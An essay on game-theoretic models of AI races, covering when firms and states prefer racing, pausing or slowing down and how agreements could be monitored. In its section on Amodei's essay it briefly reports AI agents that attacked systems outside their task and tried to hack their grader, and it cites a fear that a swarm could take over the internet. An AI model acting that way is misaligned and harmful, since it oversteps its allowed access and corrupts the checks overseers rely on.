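Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might fight even when both would prefer a bargain. They may hide their strength and bluff about it, which can leave each side overestimating its chances. Or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. He illustrates the second problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

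A and B face the same difficulty. If A signs up to the slow lottery but secretly races while B keeps to the schedule, A gets 60 and B gets −36, as in any one-sided race. The deal is worth 33 to each if both keep it, and an open race is worth 12 to each. The better agreement therefore turns the game from Deadlock into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both prefer the deal to an open race but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

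If B discovers A's cheating in time, it can race too, which reduces A's payoff from 60 to 12. A will therefore keep the deal if B has at least a 56% chance of catching it in time. A laggard is harder to deter. If B has only a 20% chance of winning on the slow schedule but would still win with a secret sprint, it will cheat unless A has about an 80% chance of catching it. A has no reason to cheat in that case, because the slow lottery is worth 67.2 to A and sprinting alone is worth only 60.

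Repeated dealings often help rivals to cooperate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* includes a proof that the threat of ending cooperation can sustain it if the players are patient enough and likely enough to notice cheating. But Fearon points out that such threats fail when cheating can eliminate the victim, who then can't retaliate. A decisive advantage has this effect, so B must catch A cheating before A wins.

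Sharing the prize has the same problem. Powell argues that bargains break down when power is about to shift greatly and quickly. The side that expects to become stronger would like to promise a generous settlement, but everyone knows it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. A racer's promise to divide its winnings is similar, and it becomes less credible as the winner's advantage becomes more decisive. A limit on speed is easier to enforce because each racer has to keep to it while the other can still respond.

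Labs in the same country have a government that can impose a common rule on them. Without such a rule, restraint by one lab achieves little. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace the rule would set, the others cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Companies that agree on a pace among themselves may also violate competition law. The White House accord that several companies signed in September 2026 doesn't limit their speed.

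### Catching a cheat in time

States have no government above them to enforce an agreement, so they must monitor each other. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, once their AI matches top human experts. Each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

Gan's companion paper examines when two countries would keep to such a pause. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. A 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the expected payoff from 3.2 to 2.5. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country, the gain from pausing instead of racing.

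A secret project by the follower has to be detected before it catches up with the paused leader. A project started at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding chips, one started a year into the pause would take 8.6 months, and one started after two years would take 5.7. As this time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring. From 18.9 months into the pause, adequate monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them, even if neither country has cheated and the gap between their models hasn't changed.

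Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until at least month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the victim needed two months to restart its own programme, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. A verified commitment by both countries to the same safety research would extend it to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to them. Since the limit depends on new chips, a treaty that also restricted their number should last longer.

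These payoffs and costs are also illustrative, and the dates depend heavily on them. The limits are still well short of both a five-year pause and the 51 months by which the common rule delays the three labs. Deterrence also doesn't guarantee safety, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Closely matched racers need an agreement most but would find it hardest to enforce, because they have the least time to respond. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the two countries can't sustain an agreement at the basic cost of monitoring. A leader that is far enough ahead may not need one. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft thesis, models a leader that must move fast enough to discourage a follower from overtaking. With a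 small lead, the race is worth 4.9 to the leader, compared with 6 for having no AI and 6.7 for developing it at the best pace. If the lead were twice as large, the leader could choose the best pace and still win.

Higher stakes don't always make an agreement easier. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, Gan finds that the leader would rather let a cheating rival win than restart the race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk is low enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for adequate monitoring almost immediately.

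Inspection can also be dangerous. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. Gan's monitoring costs cover only resources, not this danger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with successful cases of arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable on most of them. That comparison is qualitative, and its result could change with better ways of tracking chips or auditing data centres without revealing their secrets. Until racers have such tools, they may still choose to race even if they agree that a slower schedule would suit them all.

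## Can racing be the racers' best option even if it ends in disaster?

A common schedule suited Gan's three labs because they lost little by slowing down and avoided a likely catastrophe. In other races, the racers lose more by slowing down than they gain. Two firms can then prefer racing to every other combination of speeds, including one that carries no risk, and keep preferring it until disaster strikes.

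Fudenberg and Koh prove in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that racing can be the racers' best option even if it ends in disaster. Their model also covers races that look the same from outside but that neither firm wants.

### Racing ahead of safety

At every moment, each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1, which neither firm can change. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Past that threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is past the threshold, and it continues if that firm pauses there.

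Until disaster strikes, a firm's profit at each moment is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. Each firm tries to maximise its expected profits, discounted at rate r.

If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace themselves, moving at speed g to stay level with safety research, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk. Suppose that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is past the threshold, and that both firms start exactly on it. For each unit of initial profit, racing forever is worth

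1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

and pacing forever is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

The hazard acts like an addition to the firm's discount rate, because the possibility that profits will stop at any moment lowers their present value just as heavier discounting would.

Racing is worth more than pacing when the hazard λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth both firms get when they race together. Another cut-off, (1 − g)α, determines whether a firm would slow down while its rival races on. A firm that is level with its rival or behind it makes nobody safer by slowing down, since the rival still goes past the threshold. A leader that is level with safety research can avoid the hazard until its rival catches up, but it gives up growth of (1 − g)α in the meantime, so it slows down only if λ is higher than that.

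The table uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 5, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing only its own.

| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Chance of disaster within one unit of time if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2326 | 0.2222 | 26% | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2083 | 0.2222 | 55% | Racing or pacing |
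| 1.2 | 0.1923 | 0.2222 | 70% | Pacing |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is 25 years, profits grow by 4% a year when both firms race and by 2% when both pace, the firms discount the future at 20% a year, and the three hazards are 1.2%, 3.2% and 4.8% a year.

### A race that both firms want

At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth about 5% more to each firm than pacing, so both prefer to race. They do so knowing that the chance of disaster is 26% after one unit of time and 78% after five, and that it approaches certainty as the race goes on.

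No agreement about speeds could make both firms better off. By racing, each firm can secure 0.2326 whatever its rival does, because a firm at full speed never falls behind. Any equilibrium therefore gives them at least 0.4651 in total. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no combination of speeds gives them more than this if r + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, r + λ is 5.3 and the threshold is 5. If one firm raced and the other never advanced, they would earn 0.4618 in total, slightly less than if both raced. With a discount rate of 4, they would earn more in total if only one raced, so both could gain by agreeing that one would pay the other to stay out.

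So at a hazard of 0.3, the race is Pareto efficient for the two firms and a Pareto improvement on pacing. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster than a slower schedule would, whereas war is wasteful, so the race can be efficient in a way that Fearon's argument about war seemed to rule out.

Firms may choose a course that is certain to end in disaster partly because racing makes their profits grow faster. After five units of time, racing firms have only a 22% chance of still being in business, but if they are, they earn 148 times their initial profit. Averaged over survival and disaster, they earn 33 times their initial profit, while firms that paced would earn 12 times theirs. Racing firms care only about the average, so a small chance of enormous profits can outweigh a large chance of ruin.

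Discounting explains the rest. Racing firms get 98.6% of the race's value in the first unit of time, when the chance of disaster is 26%. So at the start they care little whether disaster strikes in the fifth unit or the fiftieth.

With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't affect whether racing beats pacing, because expected profits from racing are higher at every date. The discount rate does matter when the hazard grows during the race, because more patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages. Suppose the hazard is κ times the leader's distance past the threshold. With a discount rate of 5, the firms prefer to race if κ is below about 4.9, even though at that limit the race has a 71% chance of ending in disaster within one unit of time. With a discount rate of 1.5, they prefer to race only if κ is below about 1.3, and the chance of disaster at that limit is 28%.

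Discounting also affects how the race looks ex post. In the race between A and B, at least one racer did worse than under the pause in every final state. Here, with a hazard of 0.3, both firms usually do better than if they had paced, even though every race ends in disaster. Valued from the start, a race earns each firm more than pacing forever if it lasts at least 0.55 units of time (about 14 years if a unit is 25 years), and the chance that it lasts that long is 85%. If the firms instead valued their profits from the day of the disaster, pacing would look better, because a firm that had paced would still have its whole future ahead of it.

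The preference for racing is also easily reversed. Suppose the firms' owners count the disaster itself, which may kill them, as a loss on top of the lost profits, and that this loss is the same size whenever the disaster happens. A loss of about four and a half years of initial profits would be enough to make pacing the better choice. That is roughly four-fifths of what the firm is worth at the start of the race, and many owners would surely value their lives at more than that. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone outside the firms.

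Faster profit growth makes the conditions harder to meet. In the example, the firms discount the future five times as fast as their profits grow in the race. If racing made profits grow by 50% a year, the discount rate and the hazard together would have to exceed 250% a year for the proof to apply with the same balance between α and β. At lower discount rates, both firms could still do better by racing than by pacing, but some other arrangement might be better still.

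### A race that neither firm wants

At a hazard of 0.8, both firms would rather pace than race. But if each expects the other to race forever, each does best by racing too, as in a Stag Hunt.

Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm that is slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety research. The discount rate is 3, and the danger grows as the firms race, which affects the value of racing as much as a constant hazard of 0.9 would. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and both then race, it gets 0.3396, because it gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. Two level firms that paced forever would get 0.4 each. The leader therefore needs to know what its rival will do after catching up.

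If the firms can see each other's progress immediately, each can pace as long as the other does and threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, this threat works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. In that case, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing only if they prefer to race.

Such a threat was less reliable for A and B, because a secret sprint could win the race before the victim responded. Here a firm that cheats can gain only a little ground at a time, but it has longer to build a lead if the firms keep new models private before releasing them. At a hazard of 0.8, the firms can sustain pacing if the delay between development and release is at most about 0.2 units of time, or 5 years if a unit is 25 years. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only about 15 months, because the firms have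 less to lose from the race that would follow. Outside evaluators who could see a firm's unreleased models would shorten the delay. Below a hazard of 0.5, more openness would not help, because both firms want to race.

Firms that would have preferred to pace can also come to prefer racing. Suppose that the hazard is 0.8 and both firms are already past the safety threshold. If they pause, their profits stop growing, and they remain exposed to the hazard until safety research catches up. In this example, pausing is worth less than racing if the research would take longer than about 17 months. Two firms might therefore enter a race that neither wanted and, once past the threshold, both prefer racing to pausing, even if they were wrong to start.

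In an extension to *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe a related effect, which they call having "nothing left to lose". If danger from existing technology persists after a firm stops development, the firm has less of a future to protect, so additional danger deters it less. The firm compares the profit growth it would get by continuing with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the present hazard and λ′ is how fast it rises with further development. Suppose r is 5% a year and each year of development adds 2 percentage points to the annual hazard. With no existing hazard, a firm would stop once further development added less than 40% a year to its profits. With an existing hazard of 15% a year, it would continue until the gain fell below 10%.

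### When distrust makes disaster certain

The main model of *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and removes all further danger. In the version that Fudenberg and Koh use to study trust, both firms would gain if they stopped together immediately. But each fears that its rival might be irrational and never stop.

With their illustrative numbers, stopping together is worth 10 times current profit to each firm, and racing forever is worth 1.18 times. Stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74 times, since the firm stays in danger and also falls behind. A firm loses little by stopping alone compared with what it gains if both stop, so the firms don't need much trust. If news that a firm has stopped takes two units of time to arrive on average, disaster is certain in every equilibrium only if each firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9% chance of being rational.

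Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms might stop immediately or never. Above 17%, stopping first becomes attractive enough to make an endless race unlikely. If two rational firms each think the other has a 50% chance of being rational, the chance that they never stop is at most 4.4%.

Both this race under low trust and the earlier race with a hazard of 0.3 end in certain disaster. In the earlier race, the firms turn down a completely safe alternative because they earn more by racing. In the low-trust race, they lose almost nine-tenths of what they could have had by stopping together.

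Better information doesn't always help the firms coordinate. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes longer than about 2.3 units of time on average, rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment. If news travels somewhat faster, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and the agreement collapses. A firm is willing to stop first, hoping its rival will follow, only when news takes less than about 0.6 units.

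### Racing at an expected loss

The economic literature on AI races goes back to *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model, in which each team can develop AI faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's precautions alone determine the chance of a disaster, which would destroy all the value of the technology. When one team cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, the others have a reason to do the same. This incentive also depends on the teams' enmity, or how much each minds losing to another.

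Equally matched teams in that model would all prefer that everyone take more care, because each would keep its chance of winning and face less risk. In that sense, they are trapped into choosing too little safety. But one team always develops AI in the model, so we can't use it to tell whether they would prefer the race to a permanent pause.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, shows how severe such a trap can be. Each player decides how tightly to restrain its own technology. Looser restraints improve its chance of winning, but the least restrained technology determines everyone's risk of catastrophe. Suppose there are two players, and winning is worth 0.1, losing 0, and catastrophe −1. If both keep their technology completely safe, each gets 0.05 on average. If both drop all restraint and this brings a 20% chance of catastrophe, each gets −0.16 on average.

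Even so, dropping all restraint is always an equilibrium, because a player who is careful alone reduces its own chance of winning without reducing anyone's chance of catastrophe. If a small technical advantage is decisive enough, dropping all restraint is the only equilibrium in which the players don't randomise, however little they care about winning.

One cautious player can't stop such a race. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, was prepared to abandon the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. That threshold would make the destruction of the earth more than 300,000 times as bad as having the bomb was good, by the formula for a lone racer. But the most reckless player determines how much restraint the others can sustain, so a rival with Compton's caution would have to match that player's recklessness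 or accept a worse chance of winning.

### The point where the racers start to gain

Tan's suicide region covers cases in which even the racer that deploys its AI first expects to lose by doing so. To find the region's limits for A and B, let W be the value of victory, previously 100, and keep the risk of extinction at 20%. If A deploys first and B stops, A's expected utility is 0.8W − 20. If B deploys first, A's expected utility is −36. Each racer would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so whenever W is positive.

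If W is below 25, the first to deploy expects to do worse than under a joint pause, so both racers are in the suicide region. If W is between 25 and 70, the first to deploy expects to gain, but the race is still a trap because, before they know who will be first, each has an even chance of being the follower, who gets −36, and the average payoff is below 0. Both accept the gamble only when W is above 70.

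Tan compares the race with the choice of a social planner who adds the payoffs of the two racers and counts nobody else. With the payoffs of A and B, that planner would also deploy only when W is above 70, because when two racers have identical payoffs and equal chances, their total is positive exactly when each expects to gain. The planner's threshold therefore shows when the race becomes good for the racers, but not whether it is good for the world.

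Racers can deploy too early even when both would accept the gamble later. In Tan's model, the value of the AI changes over time, and each racer deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. If the value of victory gradually rose from 10 to 100, A and B would both gain by waiting until it passed 70, but they would deploy near the start, when each expected a net loss.

Sharing the prize would remove the hurry. Tan calculates that the follower would need a share of

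(1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

where π is the chance that the AI is safe, D is the harm from catastrophe and I is the cost of development. If development costs little compared with the expected harm, the share is close to a half. Tan also considers making the first to deploy put up collateral that it would forfeit for releasing an unsafe AI. To remove the trap completely, the collateral would have to be twice the cost of catastrophe, which Tan accepts is impossible when the catastrophe is global ruin. A smaller sum would still make early deployment less attractive.

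The model is pessimistic partly because Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so a racer that waits can't persuade its rival to wait too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader's pause can lead to permanent restraint on both sides. That approach suits the stage of a race when firms have several years to respond to each other's progress, while Tan's suits the stage when a rival is about to release a decisive AI and there is less time to respond.

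*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. The size of the market determines which of the two kinds of race the firms are in. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for them if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets the expected value is negative, but the firms still race.

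In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda says a firm has reason to race because staying out would not protect it from a catastrophe. A had the same reason to race once B raced.

In this model, adding firms makes the race more dangerous because dividing the industry's resources among them shifts spending from safety to speed. In Polborn's earlier model, the pressure to be reckless is greatest with only two players. Players in that model lose nothing directly by being careful, and a small drop in care is less likely to decide the winner when there are many players. With ten players in the example above, the pressure is a little over a third of what it is with two. Whether merging AI companies would make a race safer therefore depends on whether the danger comes mainly from dividing safety resources among too many firms or from close rivalry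 between the leaders.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms. This may be because firms that expect to gain from AGI have more reason to protect those gains.

In the model, AI companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each firm spend more on safety without falling behind. But asking for regulation doesn't prove that a firm would rather see the race cancelled. The labs in Gan's model would welcome a common limit on speed, yet they prefer even an unrestricted race to a permanent pause. A company's support for slower development is therefore evidence that it wants better odds. To tell whether it accepts the gamble,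 we would need to know whether it prefers racing to stopping altogether.

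## Do real developers and governments accept the gamble?

Two heads of AI companies have answered a question close to this one. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. As Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin*, he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer it and that it would be "better for the world", but he thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

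If both men meant that their companies would be better off under a joint pause, the companies have not accepted the gamble. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, and they race because they can't count on their rivals to stop. Fudenberg and Koh read the exchange this way.

However, the head of a company can think a pause would be better for the world and still expect the company to do better by racing. The length of the pause also matters, because the pause between A and B cancels the prize, while a pause of a year or two only postpones it. Gan's labs would rather race at a 75% risk of catastrophe than stop permanently, but they would gladly stop for a year.

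### The odds they give

Some leaders have estimated the risk. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that he saw a 20% chance of annihilation. Amodei said at a conference that September that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In a January 2026 essay, he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

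The implications of such a number depend on how bad the speaker thinks extinction is. If two evenly matched racers put the risk at 25% and, like A and B, think losing is a fifth as bad as winning is good, they prefer racing to a mutual pause only if they think extinction is less than 1.2 times as bad as winning is good. If they think it is between 1.2 and 3 times as bad, both prefer a mutual pause, but each would break it. Above 3 times, each would keep to the pause as long as the other did. At a 20% risk, the two thresholds are 1.6 and 4.

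Most people would surely consider everyone's death more than four times as bad as any victory is good. A leader who agrees and believes these odds has good reason to want a joint pause, so the answers at Davos are believable. But Amodei's 25% includes disasters that leave most people alive, and a leader who expects AI to save many lives would also count the loss of those lives against pausing.

### Calls to slow down

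In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities may grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

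In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

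He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others could check what the companies were doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk soon backed the call.

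Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting progress, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He expected companies to gain that time without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. His proposal is close to a slow lottery, which even companies that accept the gamble would welcome, unlike the kind of pause that A and B turn down.

The essay also contains some evidence on the harder question of whether Amodei would give up AI. He objects that not building it would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. A joint pause that everyone kept would remove the second objection but not the first. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone with these views could easily prefer a risky race to a permanent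 pause, though Amodei doesn't say at what risk he would change his mind.

### When talk is cheap

All of these people kept racing while they called for restraint. They may still have been sincere, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma even a racer who wants a joint pause does better by racing until there is one.

But a racer who didn't want a pause might say the same things. A gains if B stops, whatever A intends to do. At a 20% risk, B's stopping is worth 48 to A if A is racing and 36 if A has stopped. A also gains in both cases at 40% and 60%. So in Deadlock, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, A has a reason to encourage B to stop, and B can't tell from that encouragement which game they are in.

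A takes some risk by publicly calling for a pause it doesn't want. If the call had a 5% chance of bringing about a pause, it would lower A's expected payoff by 0.6, since A values the race at 12. A small gain in reputation would make up for that loss.

Sceptics note that such a reputation could be valuable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he notes that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

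Actions that could hurt a company's own interests are better evidence. Giving outsiders broad access to a company exposes its secrets and makes later cheating harder, so a company that wanted no agreement would be unlikely to volunteer for it. Asking for a binding law is also riskier than asking rivals for restraint, because a legislature might pass one. Earlier in 2026, Amodei called for AI regulation modelled on the US aviation regulator. His follow-up essay proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

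These steps make it hard to believe that Anthropic is content with the race as it stands. But they don't show whether it would accept a lasting halt or wants a safer route to the same prize. Only support for an enforceable halt would show which, and none of the September proposals included one.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, the heads of leading technology companies met President Trump to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. They committed to internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, but the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It also has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Basu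 (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Audits could still make a race safer if they led companies to do more safety work. But in Gan's model, each lab still gains as much from speed as before, so the accord doesn't slow the race. Gan also considers a much stronger measure that makes every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 54% if the labs keep racing, and to 4% if they also coordinate their speed.

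The leaders of four of the six companies had just backed pacing, but those companies signed an accord that left it out. Their signing is weak evidence about whether they want a speed limit. A company that wanted one had no reason to refuse, because refusing would not have produced it, and a company that wanted to race flat out gave up little by signing. The signing is better evidence of what the US government was prepared to ask of them.

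### Why states race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national race in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies must get it before China. He also wanted a lead of two years rather than two months, so that the country ahead could spend some of that time making its AI safe. He doubted that a treaty would hold, since a country that broke it could win before the others caught up.

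Much of this is an argument against stopping alone, or against trusting a treaty that a rival could break. A state with no other reason to race would welcome a pause that nobody could break, as would the survival-minded states in Katzke and Futerman's example.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman oppose a national race of the kind Aschenbrenner wants. They contend that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, a rival about to lose the race might go to war to prevent that. Rushing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. If the winner keeps control, so much power in so few hands could destroy democracy at home.

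In the running example, if racing also brought a 10% chance of a war as bad as extinction, the total risk would be 30%, just above the 28.6% that A and B would accept. A threat to the winner's own institutions would lower the value of victory, and both racers would refuse a 20% risk if that value fell below 70. Neither change has to be large for the racers to refuse the gamble. But a government would dismiss the first danger if it thought deterrence would prevent a war, and the second if it trusted its own institutions.

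The official American position is closer to Aschenbrenner's. In its July 2025 *action plan* for AI, the US government describes the country as the global leader in AI models and computing hardware. It proposes to turn that advantage into a lasting alliance, enforce export controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the signing of the accord, praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

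China's government uses more cooperative language. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to stay under human control and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither proposal includes a pause, and both are compatible with catching up as fast as possible.

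The American plan emphasizes keeping a lead, which suggests that the government values winning for its own sake. But whether it has accepted the gamble also depends on how risky it believes the race is. A government that thinks extinction very unlikely isn't knowingly accepting a 20% chance of it. If A put the risk at 1%, it would value the race at 38.6 and consider it fairly safe. So a state can prefer racing to pausing without having agreed to anything like the gamble in the example.

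### Once someone is ahead

Suppose that A and B accept the race with equal chances of winning, and that A then learns it has only a 10% chance of winning if the world survives. At this interim stage, with the risk of extinction still at 20%, A has an 8% chance of winning, a 72% chance of losing and a 20% chance of dying. The race is worth 8 − 14.4 − 20 = −26.4 to A, and 72 − 1.6 − 20 = 50.4 to B.

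The table compares the race with the alternatives. In the slow lottery, the odds of winning stay the same and the risk of extinction falls to 5%. In the last row, the laggard cuts corners, which doubles its chance of winning if the world survives but raises everyone's risk of extinction to 25%.

| Arrangement | Laggard (A) | Leader (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −26.4 | 50.4 |
| A stops and B races on | −36 | 60 |
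| Joint pause | 0 | 0 |
| Slow lottery | −12.6 | 78.6 |
| Race in which A cuts corners | −22 | 32 |

A no longer accepts the gamble, but it keeps racing because stopping alone would be worse. Its best outcome in the table is a joint pause, which B would refuse.

Both racers prefer the slow lottery to the race, which may help explain why pacing won support from the head of the leading company and the heads of its rivals. But B, the leader, gains about twice as much from it as A, the laggard, who would still prefer that everyone stop. A would prefer the slow lottery to a pause only if the racers raised A's chance of winning to just over 21%. B would still get 66 under that deal.

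Without a bargain, A has a reason to cut corners, because it gains 4.4 by doing so, while B loses 18.4. A would accept the extra five percentage points of extinction risk for anything that raised its chance of winning from 10% to more than about 15%. B would not accept them even for certain victory, which would be worth 75 − 25 = 50 at the higher risk, slightly less than the 50.4 it already has. A, the laggard, is less careful because it already expects to do badly even if the world survives, so it has less to lose.

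Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe studied laggards who gamble in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They modelled a race to deploy a risky technology in which the racers can learn more by waiting. The leader can use some of its lead to learn, but a laggard that waits may lose. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a long American lead would give the United States time to be careful but would also leave China with less to lose by being reckless. The lead makes the world safer only if the laggard is too far behind for recklessness to help it.

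News about the technology can also change racers' minds, and it may change both at once. If A and B were still level but learned that the risk was 30% rather than 20%, the race would be worth −2 to each, and both would want to stop. Amodei's essay describes such a change. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he changed his mind after the faster progress and the incident of 2026.

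### People in a laboratory race

The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests that people behave like the laggard in the table. The study recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each person played a technology company. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of stopping after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

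Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback. A player who always chose unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer the setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The experimenters had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (a standardised effect of 0.03). The differences between the 10% group and the other two were modest, at 0.34 and 0.32. Players' risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

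These players accepted a lot of risk. When the maximum risk was 90%, a winner who chose unsafe 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. Two players could expect 59 units each if both always chose safe, and about 7 each if both always chose unsafe.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The experimenters looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. In the regression they had planned, the link was weaker and just short of statistical significance.

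The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. That result is barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. After a round in which both had chosen unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, being behind did not make players less safe.

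The game also differs from an AI race in that only the winner bears the risk. A player who takes risks and still loses keeps all the earnings from each round, so a laggard can be hurt by its own recklessness only if it wins. The only harm a player faces from a rival's recklessness is losing the prize. In the race between A and B, extinction would kill the loser too. The experiment is therefore evidence about how rivals respond to each other, but not about whether they would accept a shared risk of extinction.

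### Language models in the same race

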